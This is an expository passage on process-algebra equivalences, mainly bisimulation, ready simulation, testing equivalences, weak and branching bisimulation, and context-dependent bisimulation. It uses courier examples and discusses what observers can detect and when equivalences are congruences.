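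This still leaves V and W equivalent. W can do everything V can, since it contains V as one of its options. V can also match W, whose only new move is the a that leads to b.c. V matches it with the a that leads to b.c + b.d. Both states offer only b, and when b.c moves to c, b.c + b.d can move to c as well.

V and W are not bisimilar, however. The attacker plays a in W and reaches b.c, and the defender must move to b.c + b.d. The attacker then switches to V and plays b to reach d. The defender's only b leads to c, which cannot match d. The corresponding formula, ⟨a⟩[b]⟨c⟩true, means that the system can do a and reach a state where c is possible after every b. It is true of W and false of V.

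A communication link that sometimes loses messages has the same structure. It receives a message, waits, and then either delivers the message or reports that it was lost. In one design, the link can lose a message only during the wait, which gives `in.(wait.lost + wait.out)`. In another, it can also lose a message on arrival, which adds the option `in.wait.lost`. The two designs are not bisimilar, although a user who receives a loss report cannot tell when the loss occurred.

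### The objection of Bloom, Istrail and Meyer

The lossy link comes from Bloom, Istrail and Meyer's *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (2003; preliminary version 1988). They hold that two programs should count as different only if the difference can show up "at the terminal". In their framework, the observer sees only completed traces but may first place the program in any context, meaning a larger program with a gap in it. No CCS context gives V and W different completed traces, yet bisimilarity, the standard equivalence for CCS, distinguishes them.

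One possible answer is that CCS has too few operators. Bloom and colleagues consider adding an operator not-bisim(x, y), which emits a signal exactly when x and y are not bisimilar, but reject it because it assumes the distinction it is meant to justify. A similar operator would justify any other relation, including one that separates a from a + a. They also knew of nobody who wanted not-bisim in a programming language.

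They therefore asked which operators are reasonable and proposed a format for the rules that define them, called GSOS. The premises of a GSOS rule say which actions the operator's arguments can or cannot do at present. The conclusion gives one action of the compound system and what the system then becomes. For example, this rule defines an operator that lets x do a only while b is also possible:

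if x –a→ x′ and x –b→ x″, then a-if-b(x) –a→ a-if-b(x′)

The operators of CCS fit the GSOS format, and so do others that CCS can't express, including a-if-b and an operator that continues with two copies of its argument. If two systems are bisimilar, applying the same GSOS operator to both gives bisimilar results.

The main theorem is that two systems with finitely many choices in each state have the same completed traces in every GSOS context if and only if they are ready-simulation equivalent. Therefore, no GSOS operator can reveal the difference between V and W.

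To see why ready simulation is enough, suppose a ready simulation relates s to t, and some rule lets a context containing s act. If a premise requires s to do an action, t can match it. If a premise requires that s cannot do an action, then t can't do it either, because s and t have the same actions available. The same rule therefore lets the context act with t in place of s, and the corresponding parts of the resulting systems are again related. A premise can test which actions a process can do now, but not whether c will be possible after every b the process could do.

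To prove the converse, Bloom and colleagues added two operators to CCS, one that copies a process on request and one that lets a tester feed the process one action at a time. With these they could test any Hennessy–Milner formula in which boxes occur only in the form [a]false, meaning "a is impossible". The test emits a signal t for each diamond it passes and a signal f if the system does something the formula forbids. The formula holds exactly when some run produces a t for every diamond and no f. The formula that separates V from W contains [b]⟨c⟩true, which does not have the permitted form.

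Bloom and colleagues still recommend bisimulation as a proof method. Bisimilar systems are always ready-simulation equivalent, so proving bisimilarity also proves the weaker equivalence. Bloom had used bisimulation to verify a scheme for compiling programs into silicon, and found bisimilarity no harder to prove than ready-simulation equivalence.

### Exploring every branch

Milner had already described an observer who could detect the difference between V and W. Suppose the weather determines which b a system does when it has several, and the observer can control the weather, which has only finitely many kinds. The observer lets a happen, makes one copy of the system for each kind of weather, and tries b on each copy in a different kind. If c is then possible on every copy, the system is W. With V, at least one kind of weather leads to d.

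Exploring all the branches in this way is called global testing. Abramsky (1987), in *Observation Equivalence as a Testing Equivalence*, formalised it as a language of tests and proved that these tests characterise a version of bisimilarity that allows for silent steps. The important operator is ∀, which combines the outcomes of all possible runs of a test into one outcome, a pass only if every run passes.

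Let t be the test "do b, then c". On the state b.c + b.d, t can pass or fail, so its set of possible outcomes is {pass, fail}. On b.c it always passes, so the set is {pass}. The test ∀t therefore always fails on b.c + b.d and always passes on b.c. When the test "do a, then ∀t" runs on the whole systems, V always fails it, while W passes if its a leads to b.c.

An observer this powerful can thus detect the differences that bisimilarity captures, but can also detect others. Van Glabbeek points out that someone who controls the weather can also learn which weather causes which step. Suppose two couriers both have the graph of Q, but one delivers to the first address when it is sunny and to the second when it rains, while the other does the opposite. They are bisimilar, but this observer can tell them apart on the first sunny day. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou suggested that the observer could instead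 repeat each experiment until every branch had very probably occurred. That observer could also estimate how often each branch occurs, which bisimilarity also ignores.

Another reply to Bloom and colleagues is to allow more general rules. Ulidowski reports that Jan Friso Groote found a rule format whose contexts separate any two systems that are not bisimilar, but doubts that anyone could build many of the operators it permits, because a component's behaviour would have to depend on more than an outsider can observe.

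Ulidowski then tried to establish how much an outside observer can detect. A local experiment may attempt an action and see whether the system accepts or refuses it. It may also copy the system, experiment on each copy separately, and combine the results at the end. A global experiment may combine the results of all possible runs of a test at any point.

According to Ulidowski's theorem, tests built from actions, refusals and copying are as powerful as local tests can be. Adding any other monotone and linear operator does not let them distinguish more processes. An operator is monotone if a better result for one part of a test never makes the overall result worse. It is linear if the overall outcomes can be found by taking one run of each part at a time and collecting the results. The operator ∀ is not linear, because it needs the whole set of runs at once. The equivalence these tests define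 is a form of ready simulation adapted to silent steps.

Ulidowski calls part of this argument informal, and the argument depends on accepting linearity as the right definition of a local experiment. That definition seems reasonable for an observer who cannot influence the system's hidden choices, since such an observer sees only individual runs and never knows whether it has seen them all. The limit does not apply to an observer who can influence those choices.

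### Which observer suits which agent?

In practice, what an observer can do depends on their access to the agent.

| Access to the agent | What the observer can do | Equivalence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A record of its actions | Watch | Trace equivalence |
| A record that also shows when it has stopped | Watch and recognise the end | Completed trace equivalence |
| Live interaction, one run at a time | Block actions and see refusals | Failures, or failure traces if the run can continue after a refusal |
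| Saved states that can be restored | Copy the agent and see refusals | Ready simulation |
| Control over all its hidden choices | Explore every branch | Bisimilarity and finer distinctions |

Copying is realistic for many programs. Ulidowski notes that an operating system can often copy a program with a routine that dumps its state, and that a distributed program also needs a protocol to coordinate the dump. The copy has to include everything that affects the program's next steps. If the program depends on a remote service that keeps its own records, restoring the program's memory does not return the service to its earlier state.

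An observer can't copy a human courier or undo a delivery. Customers of a deployed program usually can't copy it or return it to an earlier state either, even if the company that runs it can save and restore its state. They can try an action, see whether the program accepts it and carry on from there, so failures or failure traces describe what they can find out. An engineer who wants to replace the program without customers noticing may not need bisimilarity, and requiring it could rule out a good replacement.

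A developer may also control the source of a program's apparent randomness, such as the seed of its random number generator, which then plays the role of Milner's weather. The developer could instead treat the seed as an input to the program. If nothing else is random, the model becomes deterministic, so comparing traces is enough. The model then also distinguishes programs that offer the same choices but use the seeds differently.

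If both graphs are available and finite, an engineer doesn't have to pick an observer in advance. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (2023) gives an algorithm that decides the whole spectrum at once. It classifies Hennessy–Milner formulas by six measures, such as how deeply they nest negations, and finds which kinds of formula can separate the two systems. Its running time is exponential in the number of states. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace* (2024) extends the method to silent steps.

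### What can finitely many experiments establish?

A single run can show that something is possible. If a courier leaves and then refuses to deliver at the first address, (go, {a}) is one of its failure pairs. One successful run proves that a system may satisfy a test, and one run that ends without success disproves that the system must satisfy it.

No number of successful runs proves that a nondeterministic system must satisfy a test, unless the observer controls its hidden choices. Q may deliver to the first address a thousand times and go to the second on the next run. This also makes it hard to prove that two unknown agents differ. Suppose one courier has refused *a* after *go* and another has not in a thousand runs. The second courier may have the same graph and not have taken that branch yet. Repetition can make this improbable if we know something about the probabilities of the branches.

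An observer can conclude more from an experiment when there is a specification. If the graph of P specifies what a courier should do, a single refusal of the action a after go shows that the courier is not equivalent to P. Deterministic agents are also easier to test, because one run settles the result of a test, provided the observer can start each test from the same state. If the observer can't reset or copy the agent, they face Moore's problem that one experiment can destroy the evidence needed for another.

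Even a single refusal can be hard to establish. Van Glabbeek's machines have a blank display or a green light to show that the system has finished its last action and is waiting. If we remove the light from the version in which the observer presses buttons, the observer can test only traces, since a button that stays up may just mean that the previous action is still in progress. Most real agents have no such light, so an observer who gives up after a minute has not shown that the agent would have refused for ever.

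Finite experiments are also limited in length. If the longest experiment so far took k steps, a clock that ticks for ever looks the same as one that stops after k + 1 ticks. A known limit on the number of states removes this problem. If two systems have at most n states between them, partition refinement can produce at most n blocks. Each round except the last splits at least one block, so the splitting ends after at most n − 1 rounds. If the systems are not bisimilar, a formula of depth n − 1 or less therefore separates them.

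For deterministic agents, this means that sequences of n − 1 actions are long enough, though there may still be far too many to test. Two agents with ten states each have 20 states in total, and with three possible actions there are 3¹⁹ sequences of length 19, more than a billion. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of experiments can show that two agents are equivalent, even if both are deterministic.

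No finite experiment can distinguish the systems A and B from the previous section, even if the observer can copy the system and control every branch, although only B can do b for ever. Van Glabbeek shows that, for linear equivalences such as those based on traces and failures, two systems that agree on all finite observations also agree on the infinite ones if each state has only finitely many transitions. This result does not apply to A because it has infinitely many choices at its first step.

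## What happens when some of an agent's steps are hidden?

So far, the couriers' only steps have been departures and deliveries. An agent that deliberates also consults a map, compares routes and settles on an address, and its customers see none of this. A modeller can represent each of these as a silent step, labelled τ.

Some silent steps are handshakes between an agent's own parts, like those between the scientist and the private coffee machine. A modeller can also choose to hide other actions because nobody can observe them or because they are of no interest, as van Glabbeek (1990) explains in *Comparative Concurrency Semantics and Refinement of Actions*. A specification usually leaves out the internal work an implementation has to do, so engineers need a way to compare the two.

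Strong bisimilarity is too strict for this, because it treats τ like any other action. The couriers go.a, go.τ.a and go.τ.τ.a differ only in how many silent steps they take between leaving and delivering, yet no two of them are strongly bisimilar. In the courier with more silent steps, the attacker plays go and then silent steps until the defender cannot match one. The number of steps does not measure time, since a modeller can describe the same hour of thought as one step or as a hundred.

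### Weak bisimulation

Write s ⇒ t if zero or more silent steps lead from s to t. A relation between states is a weak bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in it meets these conditions, and also meets them with s and t exchanged:

- if s –a→ s′ for a visible action a, then t ⇒ t₁ –a→ t₂ ⇒ t′ for some t₁, t₂ and t′, with (s′, t′) in the relation;
- if s –τ→ s′, then t ⇒ t′ for some t′ with (s′, t′) in the relation.

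Two states are weakly bisimilar if some weak bisimulation contains the pair. Under the second condition, the defender may answer a silent step by staying put. The three couriers above are therefore weakly bisimilar, and so are a and τ.a. However, replacing one of those two with the other inside a choice can produce a process that is not weakly bisimilar to the original, as the next section explains.

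An engineer can also use partition refinement to check weak bisimilarity, by first building a second graph with the same states. In this graph, a single *a*-transition replaces each sequence of silent steps, the action *a*, and more silent steps. Amadio shows that ordinary bisimilarity on the second graph is the same as weak bisimilarity on the original. The second graph may have many more transitions than the original.

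A silent step can still make two agents inequivalent if it removes an option. A machine that offers both coffee and tea, a + b, is not weakly bisimilar to one that decides internally which to serve, τ.a + τ.b. The second machine can silently reach a state where it can no longer serve tea, and the first cannot.

### A courier who decides on the way

Now consider a third courier, who leaves the depot and then silently chooses an address:

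R = go.(τ.a + τ.b)

R differs from P = go.(a + b), because in P the client chooses the address. R seems closer to Q = go.a + go.b, since the courier chooses in both, although in Q the choice is made by the act of leaving and in R it comes afterwards.

Weak bisimilarity separates R from Q because only R has a state after departure from which both deliveries are still reachable. The attacker plays go in R and reaches τ.a + τ.b. The defender must answer with go in Q, which leads to a or to b. If the defender is at a, the attacker moves silently to b in R, and the defender can only stay put. The attacker then plays b, which the defender cannot match. If the defender is at b, the attacker moves silently to a instead and wins the same way.

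Testing equivalence, however, identifies R and Q. A test interacts with the courier only through go, a and b, so in any run of a test with R we can move the courier's silent choice back to the moment of departure. This gives a run with Q in which the test makes the same moves and gets the same result. Conversely, we can turn any run with Q into a run with R by adding a silent choice straight after go. The two couriers therefore agree on which tests they may pass and which they must pass. The case for identifying such systems, as Rensink and Vogler explain, is that the environment cannot influence the choice in either one, so it should not matter when the choice happens.

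The argument also covers a courier who decides before leaving, D = τ.go.a + τ.go.b. Interactive tests can't show whether a courier chose the address before, during or after departure, but they can show that the client did not choose it, because P passes a test that the other three can fail.

An observer who can save and restore the courier's state can find out more. If the observer saves R after departure but before the silent step, one copy may deliver at the first address and another at the second. If the observer saves Q after departure, every copy restored from that state delivers at the same address. Two different deliveries from one saved state therefore prove that the courier was uncommitted when the observer saved it. Identical deliveries are weaker evidence that it was committed, since the copies may have happened to choose the same address.

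A courier is committed, as the term is used here, when only one delivery remains reachable, whatever the courier intends. A courier whose only road leads to the second address is therefore committed even without having thought about it, and a firm plan does not commit a courier who could still change it.

### Should the moment of choice count?

Separating R from Q can cause problems in practice. *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum*, a chapter of Benjamin Bisping's thesis, describes a case from Bell's work on compilers. A program computes a value, A or B, then prints the header "output:" followed by the value. To save time, a compiler lets the program print the header while it is still computing. The possible outputs are the same, but only the new program can print the header before it has fixed the value. The two programs are therefore not weakly bisimilar, so Bell needed a weaker equivalence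 to prove the optimisation correct.

One candidate is contrasimilarity. Each system must match any sequence of visible actions by the other, with silent steps allowed in between, but the two swap roles after every match. Bisping and Montanari (2021), in *A Game Characterization for Contrasimilarity*, explain that it satisfies the law

x.(τ.E + τ.F) = x.E + x.F

for any visible action x. With x = go, E = a and F = b, this says that R and Q are equivalent. For systems without silent steps, contrasimilarity coincides with strong bisimilarity, so it still separates P from Q. It also separates D from R, because D can rule out an address before it leaves and R cannot, so it is stricter than testing.

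Coupled similarity lies between contrasimilarity and weak bisimilarity. Suppose one courier chooses among three addresses in a single silent step, and another may first rule out one address and choose between the remaining two later. Weak bisimilarity separates them because only the second courier can reach a state with exactly two addresses left, but coupled similarity treats them as equivalent. *A Branching Time Model of CSP* (2017) describes coupled similarity as acting like weak bisimulation on visible actions but being less strict about internal ones. It still separates R from Q.

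These equivalences also differ in how hard they are to check. *Coupled Similarity and Contrasimilarity, and How to Compute Them* includes a computer-checked proof of a polynomial-time algorithm for coupled similarity. It also proves that checking contrasimilarity is at least as hard as checking whether one system's traces include another's.

### Branching bisimulation

Weak bisimilarity can also miss a difference in when an agent commits itself. Compare two more couriers:

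M = go.(a + τ.b)

N = go.(a + τ.b) + go.b

M always leaves with the first address still open and may silently rule it out later. N can do the same, but can also leave already committed to the second address. M and N are still weakly bisimilar. If the attacker plays the go in N that leads to b, the defender reaches b in M by playing go and then the silent step. The defender can copy every other move exactly.

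Van Glabbeek and Peter Weijland use this pair, with other action names, in a joint chapter. They object that the defender passes through a state where a is possible, while the attacker passes through no such state. Hennessy and Milner had themselves insisted, when they introduced the first version of this equivalence, that a comparison of programs must consider intermediate states.

Branching bisimulation restores this requirement. For every pair (s, t) in the relation and every step s –x→ s′, where x may be τ, one of two things must hold:

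- x is τ, and (s′, t) is in the relation;
- t ⇒ t₁ –x→ t₂ for some t₁ and t₂, with both (s, t₁) and (s′, t₂) in the relation.

The same must hold with s and t exchanged. The new condition is that (s, t₁) belongs to the relation, so the defender's silent steps before x must end in a state that still matches the attacker's starting state. The defender must also match s′ immediately after x, with no further silent steps. By van Glabbeek and Weijland's "stuttering lemma", if a silent path begins and ends in states equivalent to t, every state along it is equivalent to t, so the defender can't lose an option on the way and recover it later.

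M and N fail this test. When N does go and reaches b, M can match this only by doing go and reaching a + τ.b. These two states would have to be branching bisimilar, but only a + τ.b can do a.

The difference matters for properties about what must eventually happen. Every complete run of M passes through a state where delivery at the first address is possible, but N has a run that does not. Susanne Graf and Joseph Sifakis used a similar example to show that no modal logic with an "eventually" operator can match weak bisimilarity exactly.

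It also matters if the modeller later describes the departure in more detail. Suppose go becomes two actions, load and leave. The new N can do load and reach leave.b, where the first address is already impossible. In the new M, the first address is still possible after load and can be ruled out only after leave, so the two are no longer weakly bisimilar. Their earlier equivalence depended on treating departure as a single step. Van Glabbeek and Weijland prove that this kind of refinement preserves branching bisimilarity, at least for systems without parallel parts.

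In many applications, weak and branching bisimilarity give the same result, because they agree whenever at least one of the two systems being compared has no silent steps. Van Glabbeek and Weijland report that the specification had no silent steps in every protocol verification they knew of.

### Endless deliberation

An agent might also deliberate forever. The system Dither = τ.Dither + a can always deliver, but it can also keep taking silent steps. A state is divergent if an infinite sequence of silent steps can start from it. Dither is divergent and a is not, yet the two are weakly bisimilar and also branching bisimilar, because a can match each silent step by staying put. Even Think = τ.Think, which only deliberates, is equivalent in both senses to the stopped system 0.

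Ignoring divergence is reasonable in some models. Suppose a sender keeps retransmitting a message over an unreliable channel until it arrives. Each loss is a silent step back to the same state, so the graph contains a path on which the channel loses every copy. Rensink and Vogler point out that weak bisimilarity in effect assumes the system goes round such a loop only finitely many times. This assumption lets engineers prove that the message eventually arrives.

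Must testing makes the opposite assumption. The test τ.ω takes one silent step and then signals success. Amadio notes that a system must pass this test exactly when it cannot run silently for ever, since in a divergent run the system may take every step and the test may never take its own. The system a must pass but Dither need not, so testing equivalence separates them even though weak bisimilarity identifies them. For systems without divergence, however, testing equivalence is coarser than weak bisimilarity.

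Rensink and Vogler propose a compromise called should-testing. A system passes a test if every finite run has already succeeded or could still be extended to a successful one. Dither passes a test for delivery at the first address because delivery remains possible however long Dither has deliberated, but Think fails it.

An engineer who considers endless deliberation a failure needs an equivalence that takes it into account. Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2008), in *Branching Bisimilarity with Explicit Divergence*, study a stricter version of branching bisimilarity that is compatible with "eventually" properties. As *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity* (2020) confirms, this version relates divergent states only to divergent states, so it separates Dither from a and Think from 0. We cannot tell from an LTS whether Dither will deliver. That may depend on the probability that it stops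 deliberating at each step. A later section discusses probabilistic versions of branching bisimulation, which include such probabilities.

### Two programs with the same graph

Even strong bisimilarity can relate two systems of which only one is sure to act. Van Glabbeek, Höfner and Wang (2021), in *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence*, compare two programs with variables x and y, both starting at 0. The first is a single endless loop. On each round it either adds 1 to y or, if x is still 0, sets x to 1. The second consists of two independent programs running side by side, one of which adds 1 to y for ever while the other sets x to 1. Van Glabbeek, Höfner and Wang (2023), in *A Lean-Congruence Format for EP-Bisimilarity*, write the same example in CCS. With count for adding 1 to y and set for setting x to 1, the programs are:

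One = count.One + set.Rest, where Rest = count.Rest

Two = Loop | set, where Loop = count.Loop

Both have the same graph. In the first state, count leads back to that state and set leads to the second. In the second state, only count is possible, and it leads back to that state. The systems are therefore strongly bisimilar. But One may choose count every time and never set x. The two parts of Two could run on separate machines, and Loop cannot prevent the other part from setting x.

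Whether x must eventually become 1 depends on which paths through the graph describe complete runs. The weakest useful assumption, called progress, is that a system does not stop while it can still do something. Without it, any program might halt halfway. Progress does not guarantee that x becomes 1 in Two, because the system as a whole makes progress as long as Loop keeps counting.

Fairness assumptions are stronger. Under weak fairness, if a task remains possible from some point on, the system eventually performs it. This guarantees that Two sets x, but it also guarantees that One sets x, which seems wrong. Van Glabbeek and colleagues give the example of Alice, who can choose bread with jam or a bacon and egg roll every morning. Under fairness, she must eventually eat both, even if she is a vegetarian.

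Justness is a weaker assumption than fairness. It requires that if some parts of a system are together ready to take a step without the environment's cooperation, at least one of those parts eventually takes part in some step. Alice is a single part, so eating jam every day satisfies justness. One is also a single part and takes part in every count, so it may count for ever. In Two, the part that is ready to set x has no other step to take, so justness requires it to set x. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) explains justness as extending progress from the whole system to its individual components, which makes it easier to justify than fairness.

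No equivalence defined on the graph alone can distinguish One from Two. Neither is guaranteed to set x if we allow every infinite path, and both are guaranteed to set it if we exclude the path that counts forever. In *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019), van Glabbeek had posed finding equivalences that respect justness as an open problem.

Van Glabbeek, Höfner and Wang solve this by adding a successor relation to the graph, which records which transitions survive when another part of the system moves. In Two, count does not affect the set transition, so the set transition available after count is the successor of the one available before it. In One, count and set are alternatives within a single program, so choosing count discards the old opportunity to set x, and the next round of the loop creates a new one.

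Their enabling-preserving bisimulation, or ep-bisimulation, matches both the states of two systems and the transitions available in those states. When the systems make matching moves, the successors of matched transitions must also match. Without this requirement, the definition would be strong bisimilarity. One and Two fail the requirement at the first count, because the set transition in Two then has a successor and its counterpart in One has none.

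Van Glabbeek and colleagues prove that if two paths match under an ep-bisimulation, either both satisfy justness or neither does. So if we assume justness, anything that must eventually happen in one system must also eventually happen in any ep-bisimilar system. Researchers can also supply the missing information separately, as *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers* (2026) does by keeping an ordinary LTS and adding a relation that specifies which actions can interfere with which.

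An outside observer could not get this information by watching, because One and Two can each count a million times before setting x. Someone has to know how the system divides into independent parts.

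## Do equivalent agents stay equivalent in every environment?

When an engineer swaps one part of a system for an equivalent part, whether the whole system behaves as before depends on the equivalence. The couriers P = go.(a + b) and Q = go.a + go.b have the same completed traces. When each runs in parallel with the client ḡō.ā.ω, only Q can deadlock before the success signal ω, so the two combined systems have different completed traces.

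C[E] is the result of putting E in the gap of a context C[ ]. Here the context is ([ ] | ḡō.ā.ω) \ {go, a, b}. An equivalence is a congruence if, whenever E and F are equivalent, C[E] and C[F] are equivalent for every context C[ ]. Completed trace equivalence is therefore not a congruence for CCS.

Strong bisimilarity is a congruence, and Groote and Vaandrager (1992) argue in *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence* that it should be one in any reasonable process language. Otherwise, the behaviour of a compound system would depend on details of its parts that should not matter, such as the names of their states.

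### Strong bisimilarity in larger systems

Amadio proves the result one operator at a time. For parallel composition, let R contain every pair (E | G, F | G) in which E and F are bisimilar and G is any expression. To show that R is a bisimulation, we check each kind of step that E | G can take:

- E moves alone to E′. Since E and F are bisimilar, F has a step with the same label to some F′ bisimilar to E′. The new pair, (E′ | G, F′ | G), is in R.
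- G moves alone to G′. The same G is available beside F, so F | G can make the same move. The new pair is (E | G′, F | G′).
- E and G handshake, with E doing a and G doing ā, or the reverse. F can match E's half of the handshake and reach some F′ bisimilar to E′, while G makes the same move as before. The new pair is (E′ | G′, F′ | G′).

The same argument works for the steps of F | G.

The argument for choice is simpler. If the first step of E + G comes from E, then F has a matching step to a bisimilar state, and F + G can take it. If the first step comes from G, F + G can take the same step to the same state. Prefix and restriction need similar short arguments. A larger context is built from these operators, so we can apply the results one operator at a time, working outwards from the gap.

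### A silent first step

Prefix, parallel composition and restriction preserve weak bisimilarity, but choice does not. For example, a and τ.a are weakly bisimilar, but a + b and τ.a + b are not. The attacker takes the silent step from τ.a + b to a, and the defender can only stay at a + b. The attacker then switches sides and plays b from a + b, which the defender cannot match from a.

On its own, the silent step in τ.a changes nothing that anyone can see. Beside + b, it discards an alternative.

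Rooted weak bisimilarity repairs this by requiring the defender to answer a silent first step with at least one silent step. Two states s and t are rooted weakly bisimilar if, for every step s –x→ s′, where x may be τ, there is a path t ⇒ t₁ –x→ t₂ ⇒ t′ with s′ and t′ weakly bisimilar, and the same holds with s and t exchanged. After the first step, the ordinary rules of weak bisimulation apply. Rooted weak bisimilarity therefore separates a from τ.a but still relates go.a to go.τ.a, because the silent step comes after go.

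The stricter rule separates no more agents than necessary. Suppose s and t are weakly bisimilar, but s has a silent step to s′ that t cannot match under the stricter rule. Let b be an action that neither system uses, and let s + b and t + b be the same agents with the added option of doing b. When the attacker moves from s + b to s′, b is no longer available. The defender must also reach a state where b is unavailable, which takes at least one silent step. By assumption, no such step leads to a match for s′. So s + b and t + b are not weakly bisimilar, and any congruence stricter than weak bisimilarity has to separate s from t.

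The alternative is to keep weak bisimilarity and restrict the language so that every part an engineer might exchange inside a choice comes after a visible action. Replacing such a part with a weakly bisimilar one then leaves the whole agent weakly bisimilar to the original. Amadio reports that this view tends to prevail, since most applications need only choices of this kind.

### Contextual equivalence

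We can also derive an equivalence from contexts. We choose a simple observation and call two systems contextually equivalent if no context makes them differ in that observation. Bloom and colleagues did this with completed traces as the observation and GSOS contexts, and arrived at ready simulation.

Sangiorgi (1992), in *Expressing Mobility in Process Algebras*, starts instead from barbed bisimulation. Two systems must match each other's silent steps and offer the same visible actions at every stage, but the relation does not compare what they do after a visible action. By itself, this relation is very weak. It relates a.b to a.c, since both offer only a and neither can take a silent step. In parallel with a client ā, though, each can take a silent step, after which one system offers b and the other c.

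Amadio strengthens the definition by letting the observer add parallel components and restrictions at every stage. For CCS, the resulting equivalence is ordinary bisimilarity, in both the strong and weak forms. In the proof, a client performs ā and then signals on channels that the agents do not use, which shows that the agent has performed a. A suitable client can therefore reveal everything that the labels record. The labelled definition is still easier to use, because it doesn't require checking every context.

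This does not answer the objection of Bloom and colleagues that bisimilarity distinguishes systems that nobody could tell apart at the terminal. Barbed bisimulation already requires two systems to match each other step by step, which is the requirement they questioned.

### Formats that guarantee a congruence

Language designers keep inventing new operators, and any of these could stop bisimilarity from being a congruence. Groote and Vaandrager therefore looked for a condition on the rules defining operators that would let a designer see at once that bisimilarity is a congruence.

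In the tyft/tyxt format, every premise has the form t –a→ y, where t is any expression and y is a variable. The conclusion describes a step from either a single variable or one operator applied to variables. These variables and the y variables in the premises must all be different. If every rule fits the format and its premises do not depend on one another in a circle, strong bisimilarity is a congruence.

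The format prevents a rule from depending on how a system is written. Suppose an operator h has only one rule, which says that h(a) can do c. This rule violates the format because it uses the specific expression a where the format requires a variable. The systems a and a + a are bisimilar, but h(a) can do c and h(a + a) cannot.

Unlike GSOS, the format does not allow a premise to say that an action is impossible. But it does allow lookahead, in which a rule checks what will be possible after a further step. This is enough to separate V = a.(b.c + b.d) from W = a.(b.c + b.d) + a.b.c, which no GSOS operator can do. These two rules define operators g and f:

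- if x –a→ x′, then g(x) –a→ f(x′);
- if x –b→ y and y –d→ z, then f(x) –warn→ 0.

After a, V can always do b and then d, so g(V) always does a and then warn. W can instead reach b.c after a, so g(W) may stop there. Groote and Vaandrager describe lookahead as a weak form of global testing. Even so, some systems that are not bisimilar have the same completed traces in every context built from well-behaved tyft/tyxt rules.

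### Equivalence in one environment

A congruence keeps equivalent agents equivalent in every context, which may be more than an engineer needs. *Context-Dependent Bisimulation between Processes* (Larsen, 1986) introduced a version of bisimilarity that takes the environment as a parameter.

An environment here is an LTS whose transitions represent the actions it permits. If e –a→ e′, then e lets the agent do a and afterwards becomes e′. Complements are not needed, so the environment's transition has the same label, a, as the agent's action.

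A parameterised bisimulation has a separate relation R(e) for each environment e. Whenever (s, t) is in R(e) and e –a→ e′, two conditions must hold:

- for every s –a→ s′ there is a transition t –a→ t′ with (s′, t′) in R(e′);
- for every t –a→ t′ there is a transition s –a→ s′ with (s′, t′) in R(e′).

Two agents are bisimilar in an environment e if some parameterised bisimulation has a relation R(e) that contains them as a pair. In the game, the attacker now chooses a transition of the environment from e to e′ and a transition of one agent with the same label. The defender answers with a transition of the other agent that also has this label, and the game continues with both agents in e′.

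Let All be the environment that permits every action and never changes. Two agents are bisimilar in All exactly when they are bisimilar in the ordinary sense. In an environment that permits no actions, any two agents are bisimilar.

Now take two couriers who accept orders x and y:

T = x.a + y.a

U = x.a + y.b

T delivers both orders to the first address, whereas U delivers order y to the second. In the environment x.All, the customer can place only order x at first but may do anything afterwards. The attacker must therefore start with x, which takes both couriers to a. They are identical from there, so T and U are bisimilar in x.All. No experiment that starts with x can tell them apart, even if the observer can copy the couriers and explore every branch.

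In the environment x.All + y.All, the attacker plays y, which takes T to a and U to b. The environment permits both deliveries, so the attacker plays a, and the defender cannot match it.

Even if the environment permits y, T and U remain bisimilar in it if it then blocks both deliveries, because they can never act differently.

### When does a verdict carry over?

Environment f distinguishes at least as much as environment e if any two agents that are bisimilar in f are also bisimilar in e. Larsen's main theorem is that this holds exactly when f simulates e, meaning that f can match every transition of e and continue to do so after each match.

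One direction has a short proof. Let R(e) contain every pair of agents that are bisimilar in some environment f that simulates e. If e permits a and becomes e′, then f also permits a and can become some f′ that simulates e′. Since the agents are bisimilar in f, they can match each other's a-steps and reach states that are bisimilar in f′. Each resulting pair of states is in R(e′), as the definition requires.

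The converse is much harder to prove. Grabmayer and Murgia (2025) recount in *Bisimilarity and Simulatability of Processes Parameterized by Join Interactions* that Larsen found a proof only after months of searching. The proof assumes that both environments are image-finite and that the collection of agents is rich enough. The collection is rich enough if we can always form prefixes and finite choices.

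Two agents that are equivalent in one environment are therefore also equivalent in any environment that offers no more at any stage. By the converse, if f does not simulate g, some pair of agents is bisimilar in f but not in g. For example, T and U are bisimilar in x.All but not in x.All + y.All. So knowing only that two agents are equivalent in f is not enough to conclude that they are equivalent in g. This limit also matters for goals that show only in new environments.

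"Offering no more" has to be defined by simulation, because comparing traces is not enough. The environments go.(a + b) and go.a + go.b permit the same traces, but the second does not simulate the first. Suppose two couriers, Q = go.a + go.b and P + go, are placed in each environment. P + go behaves like P but may also leave with nothing to deliver.

In the environment go.a + go.b, the couriers P + go and Q are bisimilar. If the environment permits only a after go, the state a + b in P + go matches the state a in Q, and 0 matches b. If it permits only b, a + b matches b, and 0 matches a. In the environment go.(a + b), the couriers are not bisimilar, because the state a + b has no match in Q.

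If two agents are bisimilar in e and also in f, they are bisimilar in e + f, because the definition considers each transition of the environment separately. So if the agents are equivalent when tested with order x and then, from the start again, with order y, they don't need a separate test in an environment that offers both.

Larsen also showed how to construct the most permissive environment in which two given agents are bisimilar. For T and U, this environment permits everything except a delivery immediately after y. Grabmayer and Murgia describe later work that uses this environment, instead of a number, as a kind of distance between agents.

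### Checking part of a protocol

In *A Compositional Protocol Verification Using Relativized Bisimulation*, Larsen and Milner (1992) applied the method to the Alternating Bit Protocol, which sends messages over lines that may lose or duplicate them. Each message carries a bit. The sender repeats the message until an acknowledgement with the same bit arrives, then flips the bit for the next message. To an outside observer, the whole system should behave like a one-message buffer that accepts a message and delivers it before accepting the next.

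Larsen and Milner wanted to verify the protocol in two halves, one of which contains the sender and the line that carries acknowledgements. On its own, this half behaves in very complicated ways because it has to react to every possible sequence of acknowledgements, but the other half produces only a few of these. For example, it never acknowledges a message with the new bit before the sender has sent one. They wrote this constraint as an environment and looked for a simple specification that matched the sender's half in that environment. They admitted that splitting the proof might take more effort for such a small protocol, but expected it to help with larger systems.

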